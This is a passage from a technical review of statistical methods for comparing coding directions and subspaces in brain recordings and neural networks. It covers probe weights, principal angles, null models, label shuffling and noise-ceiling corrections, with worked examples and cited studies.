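Noise shared between units has an even stronger effect. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. One contains the signal plus a distractor, such as a heartbeat, and the other contains only the distractor. Subtracting the second channel removes the distractor, so the best weights are (1, −1), which puts half of the weight on a channel with no signal.

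In another of their examples, two conditions differ only in the first channel, with means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). The noise has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The optimal weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice as much weight as the first, even though it carries no information about the condition. Including it raises the correlation between the output and the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

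Haufe and colleagues recover the coding direction by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activity. In this example, the difference between the conditions adds 2.25 to the variance of the first channel, which makes it 3.27. The calculation is

(3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

which correctly points along the first channel. With several probes, one also has to divide by the covariance matrix of their outputs.

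For a least-squares probe without a penalty, this product is the covariance between the activity and the training labels, so a researcher could calculate it directly without training a probe. If high estimates tend to go with wide spreads, the recovered uncertainty direction will contain some of the estimate direction. Balanced data avoid this, and so does a regression that predicts each unit's activity from both variables at once.

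Measuring an angle requires keeping the signs of the recovered direction's components. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses the same correction but keeps only absolute values, which makes sense for a map of which brain areas are involved. Using absolute values to measure an angle would give 0° between (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal.

The choice of penalty can affect the angle between two probes even when both decode the same variable. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that a fitting procedure may select one of two almost equally informative measurements and drop the other. If two units carry the same signal, a penalty that favours few non-zero weights might give weights of (1, 0) on one half of the data and (0, 1) on the other. The two probes would then be orthogonal even though they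 decode the same variable from the same code.

Rescaling a unit changes the angle between coding directions and the angle between probe weights in opposite ways. In the earlier example, doubling the first unit's activity reduced the angle between the coding directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 90 to 53 degrees. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) then need their first weight halved to keep the same output, which increases the angle between them from 90 to 127 degrees. The product w·a doesn't change, because the doubling and halving cancel. To judge how much the estimate contaminates an uncertainty monitor, it would therefore be more useful to compare w·a with w·b than to measure any angle between weights.

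### Choosing the subspace

The angle between two subspaces also depends on how researchers construct them. There are three common methods:

- **Condition means.** Average the activity at each level of one variable over all levels of the other, then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions with the most variance. With three temperatures, the averages differ along at most two dimensions.
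- **Regression.** Predict each unit's activity from both variables and collect the slopes across units. This gives one direction per variable, or more if the regression includes extra terms such as the square of the estimate.
- **Probes with several outputs.** Train a probe to recognise several levels and take the subspace spanned by its weight vectors. This subspace has all the problems of probe weights.

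Averaging over the other variable also needs a balanced design, because otherwise the two subspaces will look more alike than they are.

PCA also requires choosing how many components to keep. Suppose that 99 percent of the variance due to the estimate lies along e₁ and 1 percent along e₂, while 99 percent of the variance due to uncertainty lies along e₃ and 1 percent along e₂. With one component for each variable, the angle is 90 degrees. With two, the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, because both subspaces contain e₂, even though it carries only 1 percent of the variance due to either variable. Adding components can never increase the smallest angle, so a study may be able to make it larger by keeping fewer.

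Something similar happens in real recordings. In *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded premotor neurons in three macaques that were learning which of two buttons to press for each picture. They used a version of PCA designed to find separate components for the picture and the decision, and kept only components that explained more than 1 percent of the variance. In one monkey's session, the angle between the two subspaces averaged 81 degrees. They also show an example of minor components, which explained much less variance, with an angle of 25 degrees. If these came from the same session, including them would have reduced the smallest angle to 25 degrees or less. Leaving them out is reasonable because they carry little of the signal, but "near-orthogonal" then describes only the main components.

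### Number and proportion in vision networks

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, applied these methods to two quantities in twelve image-processing networks, the total number of dots in a picture and the proportion that were white. They showed the networks 18,000 pictures of up to 30 black and white dots. For each quantity, they averaged the activity over the other one and applied PCA. They kept the number of components fixed for each network so that its angles before and after training would be comparable.

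Training on photographs increased the smallest principal angle in all twelve networks, although none of them had learned to count. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, it rose from 5.8 to 31.6 degrees. In another network it rose only from 18.1 to 18.8. After training, the angles ranged from 12 to 40 degrees, so the subspaces were still far from orthogonal. Even so, a linear probe on trained AlexNet assigned 83 percent of images to the correct one of seven proportion ranges. Before training, when the smallest angle was 5.8 degrees, the same kind of probe assigned 69 percent correctly.

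To test how the angle affects decoding, Cho and colleagues deformed the activity of each trained network so that the angle changed by up to 15 degrees in either direction, while the scatter around each condition's mean changed as little as possible. When they retrained linear probes on the edited activity, accuracy hardly changed. Multiplying the scatter without moving the means clearly affected accuracy. This is what we would expect if a retrained probe can correct for an oblique angle but not for noise.

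The angle did affect the results of an *ablation* test, in which the researchers removed all variation along one quantity's subspace and measured how much worse a fixed probe for the other quantity became. Larger angles led to less damage, but this is partly by construction. In AlexNet, the number subspace is a single direction, and removing the proportion subspace leaves a fraction sin²θ of that direction's squared length, which is 1 percent at 5.8 degrees and 27 percent at 31.6 degrees. The test also measures damage to probes that the researchers trained, so it doesn't show that the network's own later layers use the two quantities independently.

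The results also include a kind of cross-condition decoding. A classifier learned to pick which of two pictures had the higher proportion of white dots, using pictures with 1 to 15 dots, and was tested on pictures with 16 to 30, or the reverse. Across AlexNets trained in different ways, transfer was better when the angle between the directions for number and proportion was larger. But among the twelve networks, transfer got worse in six after training, even though the angle grew in all of them. In gMLP-S, the angle rose from 0.7 to 33.3 degrees while accuracy fell from 91.7 to 81.0 percent. Most of these figures come from a single copy of each network, so small differences may be chance. Transfer can get worse as the angle grows because the angle doesn't measure whether the direction for proportion stays the same as the number of dots changes.

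### How much variance a subspace captures

Principal angles treat every direction in a subspace as equally important. A different measure takes the subspace for one variable and asks what share of the activity related to the other variable falls inside it:

share captured = variance inside the subspace / total variance

Return to the planes with angles of 30 and 90 degrees. Let the plane of e₁ and e₂ be the estimate subspace, and let uncertainty move the activity within the other plane. Only the tilted vector overlaps with the estimate subspace, which captures cos² 30°, or 75 percent, of the variance along it. The total therefore depends on how much of the uncertainty signal lies along that vector:

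| Uncertainty variance along the tilted vector | Uncertainty variance along e₄ | Share captured by the estimate subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 5% | 95% | 4% |

All three rows have the same principal angles. In the middle row, the variance is evenly spread, so the share captured is the sum of squared cosines divided by the number of dimensions, 0.75/2.

The measure can differ greatly depending on the direction of comparison. In the bottom row, the estimate subspace captures 4 percent of the uncertainty signal, but if 95 percent of the estimate signal lies along e₁, the uncertainty subspace captures 71 percent of it. A study should report both percentages and the total variance of each signal, since a small share of a large signal can still cause interference.

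Ames and Churchland (2019) used this measure to study how the brain moves one arm without moving the other (*Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons*). They recorded 1,150 units in the motor cortex of two monkeys that turned a pedal with one hand while keeping the other still. Most neurons were active whichever arm was moving, so the two arms did not simply use separate groups of neurons.

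The top five principal components for one arm were computed from one version of the task and tested on a held-out version, for example one with a different starting position. They captured 65 percent of the variance in one monkey and 69 percent in the other when the same arm was moving, but only 7 and 2 percent when the other arm was moving. The same-arm figures show how much five components can capture in new data. If the components had captured only 10 percent for their own arm, 7 percent for the other arm would be much weaker evidence of separate subspaces.

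This geometry had the expected effect on linear decoders. Decoders trained on one arm's movements predicted medians of 91 and 93 percent of the variance in that arm's muscle activity in new conditions. When the other arm was moving, they correctly predicted little activity, although they had not been trained on such data. They still predicted slightly too much, and training them on movements of both arms reduced this error.

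Like Johnston and colleagues, Ames and Churchland compared codes for the same kind of signal under two conditions. If the uncertainty subspaces at 20 and 30 °C overlapped as little as those for the two arms, an uncertainty monitor trained at 20 °C would hardly respond at 30 °C. Low overlap between the estimate and uncertainty subspaces would instead make uncertainty easier to monitor.

Two signals can affect each other even when their subspaces overlap little. Ames and Churchland point out that activity that prepares a movement lies in different dimensions from activity during the movement, yet neuroscientists think the preparatory activity sets the starting point for the later activity. Low overlap can also arise by chance, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost certain to be nearly orthogonal. If learning gives neurons random preferences for the two arms,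 the signals for each arm could therefore be separate without any mechanism keeping them apart.

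## What overlap and transfer look like by chance

To judge whether 80 degrees is a large or small angle, we need to know what angle to expect between two unrelated codes. A *null model* is a way of generating results without the effect being tested. For angles, the simplest null model picks two directions at random, with every direction in activity space equally likely.

Suppose the space has d dimensions, and choose the axes so that the first one points along one of the two directions. The cosine of the angle between them is then the first entry of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine itself averages zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√d:

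| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Range of 95% of angles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 18° to 162° |
| 100 | 0.10 | 79° to 101° |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 88° to 92° |

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, so near-orthogonality needs no explanation. An angle of 80 degrees has a cosine of 0.17, which in 4,096 dimensions is 11 standard deviations from the chance mean of zero. Two directions at that angle overlap far more than expected by chance, even though a study might call them "nearly orthogonal".

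The same reasoning works for subspaces. The sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles equals the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV, the matrix that compares the two sets of basis vectors. For subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, this matrix has k₁k₂ entries whose squares average 1/d, so the expected sum is k₁k₂/d. For two random planes in 4,096 dimensions, the expected sum is about 0.001.

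Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, uses this null for a language model whose layers have 5,120 dimensions. Nadaf ran the model on identical answers, preceded by an instruction that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in activity gave a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four subject areas. Random subspaces would have an average squared cosine of 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, but the persona subspaces averaged 0.513, 657 times as much. However, subspaces for writing style, built the same way, overlapped even more, at 0.801. An overlap hundreds of times larger than this null is too large to come from random directions, but it doesn't show that personas are unusual.

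### Real activity fills fewer dimensions

The random-direction null treats all 4,096 dimensions as equally available. A network's activity usually varies much more along some directions than others, and two variables that both move activity along the busy directions will overlap even if they are otherwise unrelated. The *participation ratio* measures how many dimensions the activity effectively fills:

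participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. The ratio is n if n components have equal variance and the rest have none, so it is 1 if one component has all the variance. Variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 8²/22, or about 2.9.

Now draw two vectors x and y independently from a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance as the activity. The average of (x·y)² is Σλᵢ², and the average squared length of each vector is Σλᵢ. The squared cosine is therefore typically about Σλᵢ²/(Σλᵢ)², which is one over the participation ratio, so

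typical cosine ≈ 1/√(participation ratio)

At a participation ratio of 20, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.22, about 14 times its value for 4,096 equal dimensions. Roughly 95 percent of the angles lie between 64 and 116 degrees. An angle of 80 degrees is less than one standard deviation from the average under this null, compared with 11 under the first.

Nadaf also compared directions from separately fine-tuned copies of the model. Their cosine was 0.90, compared with an empirical null of 0.11. That null is about eight times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions in 5,120 dimensions, as we would expect if the activity varies along far fewer dimensions than the layer has.

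The random-rotation null keeps a subspace's number of dimensions but randomizes its orientation relative to the other subspace and to the high-variance directions. It tests whether two subspaces are closer than they would be if every direction were equally likely. The covariance-matched null preserves only the tendency to lie along high-variance directions, so it tests whether two variables overlap more than two arbitrary patterns of the same network's activity would.

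The result depends on which inputs are used to compute the covariance. If they are the 720 temperature series in the crossed design, the covariance includes the variance that the estimate and the uncertainty themselves produce. The random draws then lean towards both coding directions, which widens the null and makes real overlap harder to detect. A broader set of inputs reduces this effect. A single high-variance unit can also dominate the draws. If one unit has 90 percent of the variance, the participation ratio is only about 1.2, and most pairs of draws are close to parallel or opposite. Standardising the units prevents this but also changes the measured angle, so the real data need the same standardisation.

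### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling the labels requires no assumption about how the activity is distributed. In the crossed design, a researcher randomly reassigns the labels "wide" and "narrow" among the series at each temperature separately (20, 25 and 30 °C), then retrains the probe and scores it again. Repeating this thousands of times gives the range of scores to expect if the activity contained no information about spread. Shuffling removes only the link between activity and spread, so the activity, including the correlations between units, and the number of wide and narrow series at each temperature stay the same.

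Shuffling within levels matters most when the data are unbalanced. In the climate with the 80–20 split, a probe that detects only temperature has an AUC of 0.80. If a researcher shuffles all the labels together, the labels no longer depend on temperature, the shuffled scores centre on 0.5, and 0.80 looks like strong evidence of an uncertainty code. Shuffling the labels separately within hot and cold forecasts keeps the imbalance. Probes trained on these shuffled labels can also reach 0.80 by detecting temperature, so the real score is not unusual.

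The shuffle should also preserve any grouping in the data. Each pattern in the crossed design has a wide and a narrow version, so the natural scheme is to swap the two labels within each pattern independently with probability one half. The number of shuffles also limits how small the p-value can be. Nadaf notes that a p-value of 0.0001 from 10,000 shuffles is the smallest value the test can give, not an estimate of the true probability.

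Bernardi and colleagues used a more destructive version on their monkey recordings, shuffling the condition labels separately for each neuron. This keeps only the distribution of each neuron's firing rates. That was reasonable for their data, because they had recorded few of the neurons at the same time and so knew little about the correlations between them. In an artificial network, where a researcher can record every unit at once, the same shuffle would remove real correlations. The shuffled activity would then fill many more dimensions than the original, and the null would again be too narrow.

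### Why shuffling misleads about transfer

Suppose that the uncertainty directions at 20 and 30 °C are unrelated, so that any alignment between them is an accident. The separation that a probe achieves at the new temperature is its separation within a level multiplied by the cosine, so a strong signal turns a small accidental cosine into a high AUC, or into a reversed one if the cosine is negative. With noise of equal strength in every direction, 95 percent of transfer AUCs would fall in these ranges:

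| Separation within a level | Shuffled labels | Random directions, 4,096 equal dimensions | Random directions, participation ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41–0.59 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.38–0.62 |
| 3 | 0.41–0.59 | 0.47–0.53 | 0.18–0.82 |
| 10 | 0.41–0.59 | 0.41–0.59 | 0.00–1.00 |

The shuffled range assumes 80 wide and 80 narrow test series and comes entirely from sampling error. The other two ranges exclude sampling error, so in practice they would be somewhat wider.

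Shuffling the labels gives the same range of scores however strong the signal is, because it breaks the connection between the probe's output and the test labels. But in the bottom right cell, unrelated directions can produce almost any score. Nearly nine out of ten such pairs would have an AUC outside the shuffled range, and a researcher who relied on shuffling would call them significant. The researcher would be right to reject the hypothesis that the probe's output is unrelated to spread at the new temperature, but that doesn't show that the network uses related directions at the two temperatures.

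Testing in the opposite direction doesn't help much, because a probe trained at 30 °C and tested at 20 °C depends on the same cosine. An accidental alignment therefore raises or lowers both scores together. Retraining the network from different starting weights is more informative, because accidental alignments should be negative as often as positive. The probability that ten independently trained networks would all have transfer AUCs above 0.5 by accident is 1 in 1,024.

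Researchers can check whether an alignment in an animal's brain is related to something else, such as task performance, even though they can't retrain the brain from scratch. Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, recorded neurons in mice that compared two tones and, after a delay, licked a spout if the tones matched. In the medial prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained to identify the first tone while the mouse remembered it could also decode the mouse's upcoming choice during the later delay. The tone and the choice were uncorrelated by design. Their directions could still have aligned by chance, but this is less plausible because the angle between the tone and choice classifiers' directions shrank during the delay, and smaller angles went with better performance.

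### Placing the conditions at random

For CCGP, Bernardi and colleagues used a null model that keeps the conditions distinguishable but makes their arrangement random:

1. Draw a new location for the mean activity of each condition from a bell-shaped distribution that is the same in every direction.
2. Rescale the locations so that the total variance across conditions matches the real data.
3. Move each condition's cloud of trials to its new mean, and rotate the cloud by shuffling the neuron labels, separately for each condition.
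4. Calculate CCGP, and repeat the procedure many times.

This null keeps the overall strength of the signal and the shape of the noise around each mean, but removes any relation between the conditions. It tests whether transfer is better than expected from a code that separates the conditions but has no common direction for the variable. CCGP for context did not exceed this null in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

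For each kind of score, Bernardi and colleagues considered both this null and the shuffle, and showed whichever had the larger standard deviation. That was random placement for CCGP and the shuffle for ordinary decoding and the parallelism score. They ran the entire analysis on every shuffled dataset. This is essential for the parallelism score, which tends to be positive even for random data because it is the highest value across 24 possible pairings.

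They also warn against treating the scores for all 35 dichotomies as a sample of chance scores. The dichotomies overlap, so their scores are correlated. They also all describe the same activity, and the null is supposed to vary the geometry of that activity. Comparing context with the other dichotomies therefore shows how it ranks among them, but not how likely its score would be in a random arrangement.

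Random placement has the same weakness as random directions, because it treats all dimensions alike. With 400 neurons, accidental cosines would have a standard deviation of only 0.05. Drawing the locations from the activity's covariance would give a fairer range of chance cosines. For a more targeted test of estimate and uncertainty, the researcher could keep the midpoint between the wide and narrow means at each temperature and replace only the vector from narrow to wide with a randomly oriented one of the same length. This preserves the effect of the estimate and makes only the uncertainty directions unrelated.

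A null model can also represent a purely additive code with orthogonal directions. Bernardi and colleagues tested whether the monkeys' neurons used such a code by placing the eight means at the corners of a box. They chose the lengths of its sides to reproduce, on average, the measured CCGP for context, value and action, then added noise and calculated the shattering dimensionality. In 100 repetitions for each brain area, the simulated dimensionality never reached the measured one.

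### Two controls from the auditory cortex

Two subspaces can have a low overlap merely because the space has many dimensions or because the measurements are noisy. Bondanelli, Deneux and colleagues (2021), in *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, designed a separate control for each explanation. They analysed 2,343 neurons from three mice that heard 16 sounds, 20 times each, and studied the burst of activity after each sound ended. They defined a sound's subspace by the first five principal components of the response to it, and measured the overlap between two sounds as the cosine of the smallest principal angle between their subspaces. Pure tones and white noise mostly had low overlaps.

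The control for dimensionality shuffled the sound labels across the trials for two sounds and computed the overlap again. The p-value was the share of shuffles with an overlap lower than the real one. After shuffling, each set of trials is a mixture of both sounds, so with clean data the two averages would look alike and their subspaces would overlap strongly. If noise spread over thousands of dimensions swamped the signal, even these mixtures would barely overlap. The size of the space therefore doesn't explain a real overlap that is lower than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

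Bondanelli and colleagues needed to control for trial variability because activity on two trials with the same sound had a correlation of at most about 0.2. They split the 20 trials for one sound into two sets of ten and measured the overlap between the two averages. They compared this with the overlap between different sounds, also using ten trials each, so that both figures contained the same amount of noise. However, they tested the difference with a t-test over many random splits, which are not independent because they reuse the same 20 trials. Adding more splits therefore lowers the p-value without adding data.

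In both controls, the null hypothesis is that the two sounds evoke the same response. Rejecting it shows that the responses differ, but not that they are closer to orthogonal than unrelated responses would be. Two random five-dimensional subspaces of a 2,343-dimensional space would usually have an overlap below 0.1. A researcher claiming that the brain actively keeps the sounds apart would have to show an overlap lower than unrelated responses produce.

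The same study contains most of what a covariance-matched version would need. To test a model of the network, Bondanelli and colleagues generated artificial datasets that matched the means and covariances of the recordings but were otherwise as random as possible. One type matched the covariances across time and across the dimensions of neural activity, but not across sounds. Overlaps in such data would show how much overlap to expect between unrelated sounds in a population with realistic correlations.

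### When the data cannot decide

*Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)* (Prothero, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a statistical method for finding patterns shared by several datasets about the same people or objects. The paper defines a *random direction bound* as a low percentile of the angles between a fixed subspace and many random directions. For a ten-dimensional subspace and the 5th percentile, the bound would be about 65 degrees in a space with 100 dimensions and 86 degrees in one with 4,096. DIVAS treats a direction whose angle to the subspace exceeds the bound as indistinguishable from an arbitrary one.

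Ackerman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces*, used the bound to check whether patterns in the brain connections, genes and habits of 375 people reappeared in a second group, most of them close relatives of the first. They counted each principal angle below the bound as evidence that a pattern had reappeared. In a large space, even an angle of 70 degrees can pass this test. The bound is meant to allow for this because, as they warn, similar subspaces can have seemingly large angles between them in high dimensions.

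DIVAS also estimates how far a measured subspace may be from the true one. It rotates the estimated signal at random, adds noise, estimates the subspace again and records the largest principal angle between the known subspace and the new estimate. The 95th percentile over 400 repetitions serves as a margin of error. Suppose the random direction bound is 65 degrees and a candidate direction is 40 degrees from the measured subspace. To keep the example simple, use the same margin for errors in both directions:

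- With a margin of 20 degrees, the true angle is between 20 and 60 degrees. The direction isn't in the subspace, but it is closer than a random one.
- With a margin of 50 degrees, the true angle could be anything from 0 to 90 degrees. The direction could lie in the subspace or be completely unrelated to it.

Prothero and colleagues call the second outcome "completely non-informative". DIVAS avoids it by dropping the least certain dimensions until the margin is at most half the random direction bound. Many studies of coding directions have no such safeguard. If a study reports only that an angle did not differ significantly from chance, readers can't tell whether the codes are separate or the data are too noisy to show any overlap.

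### Testing for independence

Even with perfect data, failing to reject the hypothesis that two directions are unrelated would not prove that they are independent. At a participation ratio of 20, a true cosine of 0.3 is well within the range expected for unrelated directions. At that cosine, 9 percent of the variance along one direction would also appear along the other, which may be enough to disturb an uncertainty monitor.

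Showing that two directions are *more* orthogonal than chance is also hard. Only 5 percent of random pairs in 4,096 dimensions are within 0.06 degrees of a right angle, so a single pair would have to be at least that close to be significant at the 5 percent level. At a participation ratio of 20, it would have to be within 0.8 degrees. A claim of independence usually only requires showing that the overlap is too small to matter.

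An *equivalence test* is designed for such claims. The researcher chooses a margin, for example a cosine of 0.1 in either direction, and then tests both the hypothesis that the true cosine is 0.1 or more and the hypothesis that it is −0.1 or less. The test rejects both at the 5 percent level exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. If the measured cosine is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.03, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.08 and the test succeeds. It fails if the standard error is 0.06, because the interval then runs from −0.07 to 0.13. An ordinary test would find no significant overlap in either case.

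The standard error here describes how much the cosine would vary if the researcher measured the same network with new inputs, while the 0.22 for covariance-matched directions describes how much the cosine varies between unrelated codes. The two are used to test different claims, so one cannot replace the other.

The margin should depend on the consequences of overlap. In the earlier example, the estimate has a variance of 100 and uncertainty has a variance of 2. If the cosine between their directions is 0.1, the estimate adds a variance of 1 along the uncertainty direction, half as much as uncertainty itself. Keeping this contribution below 1 percent of uncertainty's variance requires a cosine below 0.014.

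Nadaf compared personas with writing style and found an average squared cosine of 0.182 between the shared persona subspace and the shared style subspace. This was below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set in advance but more than 100 times the value for random subspaces, so Nadaf describes the two as distinct but not orthogonal. An average squared cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, so the limit was suitable for showing that the subspaces differ but far too loose to show that they are independent.

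The table lists the null that must be rejected to support each claim. A claim that two codes are identical is tested against the noise ceiling, which is the overlap that two noisy measurements of the same code would show.

| Claim | Null to reject |
|---|---|
| The codes overlap | Unrelated directions with the activity's covariance |
| A probe transfers because the levels share a direction | Randomly placed condition means with the same signal strength |
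| The codes have no overlap that matters | An overlap at least as large as the chosen margin |
| The codes are more separate than chance | Unrelated directions, with the real overlap in the lower tail |
| The codes are different | One code measured twice, with overlap at the noise ceiling |
| The codes are identical, within a margin | An overlap that falls short of the noise ceiling by at least the margin |

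## Sample size and the noise in an estimated direction

The noise ceiling can be far below 1, and with small samples it can be so close to 0 that two measurements of the same code look orthogonal.

A mean-difference direction is the average activity for wide forecasts minus the average for narrow ones. Suppose the true averages are a distance δ apart, each class has n forecasts, and the activity has d dimensions, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. Each class average then has an error variance of σ²/n per dimension, so their difference has an error variance of 2σ²/n per dimension. Over all dimensions, the squared length of the error averages 2σ²d/n, and the squared length of the estimated direction averages δ² + 2σ²d/n.

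Now estimate the same direction again from new forecasts. The errors in the two estimates are unrelated, so they average out of the dot product, which leaves δ². Dividing by the squared length gives

expected cosine ≈ δ² / (δ² + 2σ²d/n)

For a strong signal, δ = 3σ, in 4,096 dimensions, the results are:

| Forecasts per class | Cosine between two estimates | Angle | AUC on new forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
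| 25 | 0.03 | 88° | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84° | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 58° | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 24° | 0.98 |

With 100 forecasts per class, the squared length of the estimation error is 82σ², while that of the signal is only 9σ². Even if the true uncertainty direction were identical at 20 °C and 30 °C, separate estimates at the two temperatures would be about 84 degrees apart.

The probe's AUC can be respectable even when the estimated direction is mostly noise. The cosine between an estimate and the true direction is the square root of the cosine between two estimates, so at n = 100 it is about 0.31. A probe that uses the estimate as its weights keeps 31 percent of the separation of 3, or 0.94, which gives an AUC of 0.75. But *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* proves that a classifier of this type does no better than guessing unless the signal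 is large relative to the square root of the ratio of dimensions to cases.

Probes on real language models also improve with little data. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), probes trained on artificial examples reached half of their eventual gain with 15 to 77 examples on three datasets. On other datasets, the learning curves were too flat to locate this halfway point.

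The table assumes equal noise in all 4,096 dimensions, which is pessimistic. In general, σ²d should be replaced by the total noise variance, which may be much smaller. Pairing in the crossed design also reduces the noise, because whatever the wide and narrow versions of a pattern have in common cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining noise depends on how much the differences vary from pair to pair. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied directions for 36 behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each computed from differences in activity between contrasting examples. Adding such a direction to the model's activity tended to change its behaviour more reliably when the differences had higher cosine similarity to one another.

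Overlapping data can make a direction look much more stable than it is. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) recognises that a probe with 32 training pairs in 2,048 dimensions might classify well and still have a noisy direction. It checks for this with a *bootstrap*, drawing 32 pairs from the original 32 with replacement, retraining the probe, and repeating the process 200 times. It counts a direction as stable if the retrained probes' average cosine with the original is above 0.8. But the retrained probes learn from the same pairs as the original, so they share its errors. For a mean-difference direction, pure noise would score about 0.71 on this test, and a score of 0.8 would correspond to a cosine of only 0.44 between estimates from separate data. Trained probes may behave somewhat differently, but 0.8 is a lenient threshold.

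### Correcting for noise

Suppose the directions at 20 and 30 °C have a true cosine of c, lengths δ₁ and δ₂, and errors with average squared lengths E₁ and E₂. If the errors are independent, the dot product of the estimates averages cδ₁δ₂, so

observed cosine ≈ cδ₁δ₂ / √((δ₁² + E₁)(δ₂² + E₂)) = c√(r₁r₂)

where r₁ = δ₁²/(δ₁² + E₁), and likewise for r₂. These are the *reliabilities*, the cosines that two independent estimates of each direction would have. To measure them, a researcher splits the data for each temperature in half, estimates the direction in both halves and takes the cosine. Then

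corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(r₁r₂)

If the reliabilities are 0.50 and 0.32, the square root of their product is 0.40. Dividing an observed cosine of 0.24 by 0.40 gives a corrected cosine of 0.60, which reduces the angle from 76 to 53 degrees.

In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) use this correction to compare coding directions in mice before and after they learned to lick towards new targets. They randomly split the trials from each period to estimate the reliabilities, then divide the correlation between periods by the ceiling those reliabilities set.

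The reliabilities must match the sample size of the observed cosine. Half the data gives a noisier direction than all of it, so if the observed cosine comes from the full dataset, the split-half values are too low. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts them:

full-sample reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

where r is the split-half value. For mean-difference directions this follows directly from the formula for the expected cosine, because doubling n halves the error. Suppose both split-half cosines are 0.33 and the observed cosine is 0.30. Without the adjustment, the corrected cosine is 0.9, and the codes seem nearly identical. With it, the reliabilities are 0.5 and the corrected cosine is 0.6.

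Correcting for noise can also confirm that a low overlap is real. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured which questions each language model answered differently when irrelevant text preceded the question. These patterns had near-zero correlations between models. On one benchmark, every model's pattern had an adjusted reliability of at least 0.75, so noise could have reduced a true correlation by at most a quarter.

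Correcting for reliability can change the interpretation of a cosine. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed emotion directions in a speech model from recordings of five speakers and compared them with directions from five others. Anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, or 53 degrees, which looks like a moderate difference. But the anger directions from the two groups of speakers had a cosine of only 0.65 with each other. If the surprise direction is about as reliable, the corrected cosine between anger and surprise is 0.92.

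The correction becomes unstable at low reliabilities because it multiplies the errors along with the signal. When both reliabilities are 0.10, it multiplies the observed cosine by ten. In 4,096 equal dimensions, chance moves the observed cosine by about 0.016, which becomes 0.16 after correction. If the noise effectively fills only 20 dimensions, chance moves the observed cosine by about 0.2, which becomes 2, and the corrected value is meaningless. Errors in the reliabilities make the correction even less stable.

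*Sound feature representations decorrelate across the mouse auditory pathway* uses a related correction and notes that it can give values outside −1 to 1 when noise dominates. The study clips such values to the nearest limit, so a corrected cosine of 3 looks like perfect agreement. Split-half cosines can also be negative by chance, which leaves the square root undefined or meaningless. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* sets the ceiling to zero in that case, but the correction would then require dividing by zero. It is safer to report the observed cosine and both reliabilities, and to correct only if the reliabilities are clearly above zero.

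### Ceilings from resampled trials

Johnston and colleagues used a noise ceiling to conclude that the value directions for left and right offers differ. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of the trials and computed the correlation between the two directions in each. For the ceiling, they paired the samples and correlated the left direction from one sample with the left direction from the other, then did the same for the right.

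This ceiling is probably too high, for the same reason that the bootstrap test of stability is too lenient. Suppose directions estimated from two separate sets of trials have a cosine of 0.5. Each bootstrap sample contains the noise of the original trials plus the noise of resampling, so if left and right had identical codes, the cosine between their bootstrap estimates would average 0.33. Two bootstrap samples of the left trials share the original noise, so their cosine would average 0.67. The cosine for identical codes would therefore be well below the ceiling. The gap is smaller with cleaner data, but it always favours the conclusion that the codes differ.

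Their other evidence doesn't have this problem. They measured the nonlinear distance, the part of the code due to the interaction, with a cross-validated method that multiplies differences from separate sets of trials so that the noise averages out. This distance was significantly above zero in four of the five regions but not in the ventral striatum, so the case for different directions is weaker there.

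In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to classify 768 patients' risk of diabetes as high or low, and told them how much worse one kind of error was than the other. They estimated one direction from how the models' activity changed when a missed case went from being described as 2 times as bad as a false alarm to 20 times as bad, and a second direction from the same change with the two errors swapped. They then split the patients in half, estimated the same direction from each half, and used the similarity between those estimates as a ceiling on how similar the missed-case and false-alarm directions could be expected to look.

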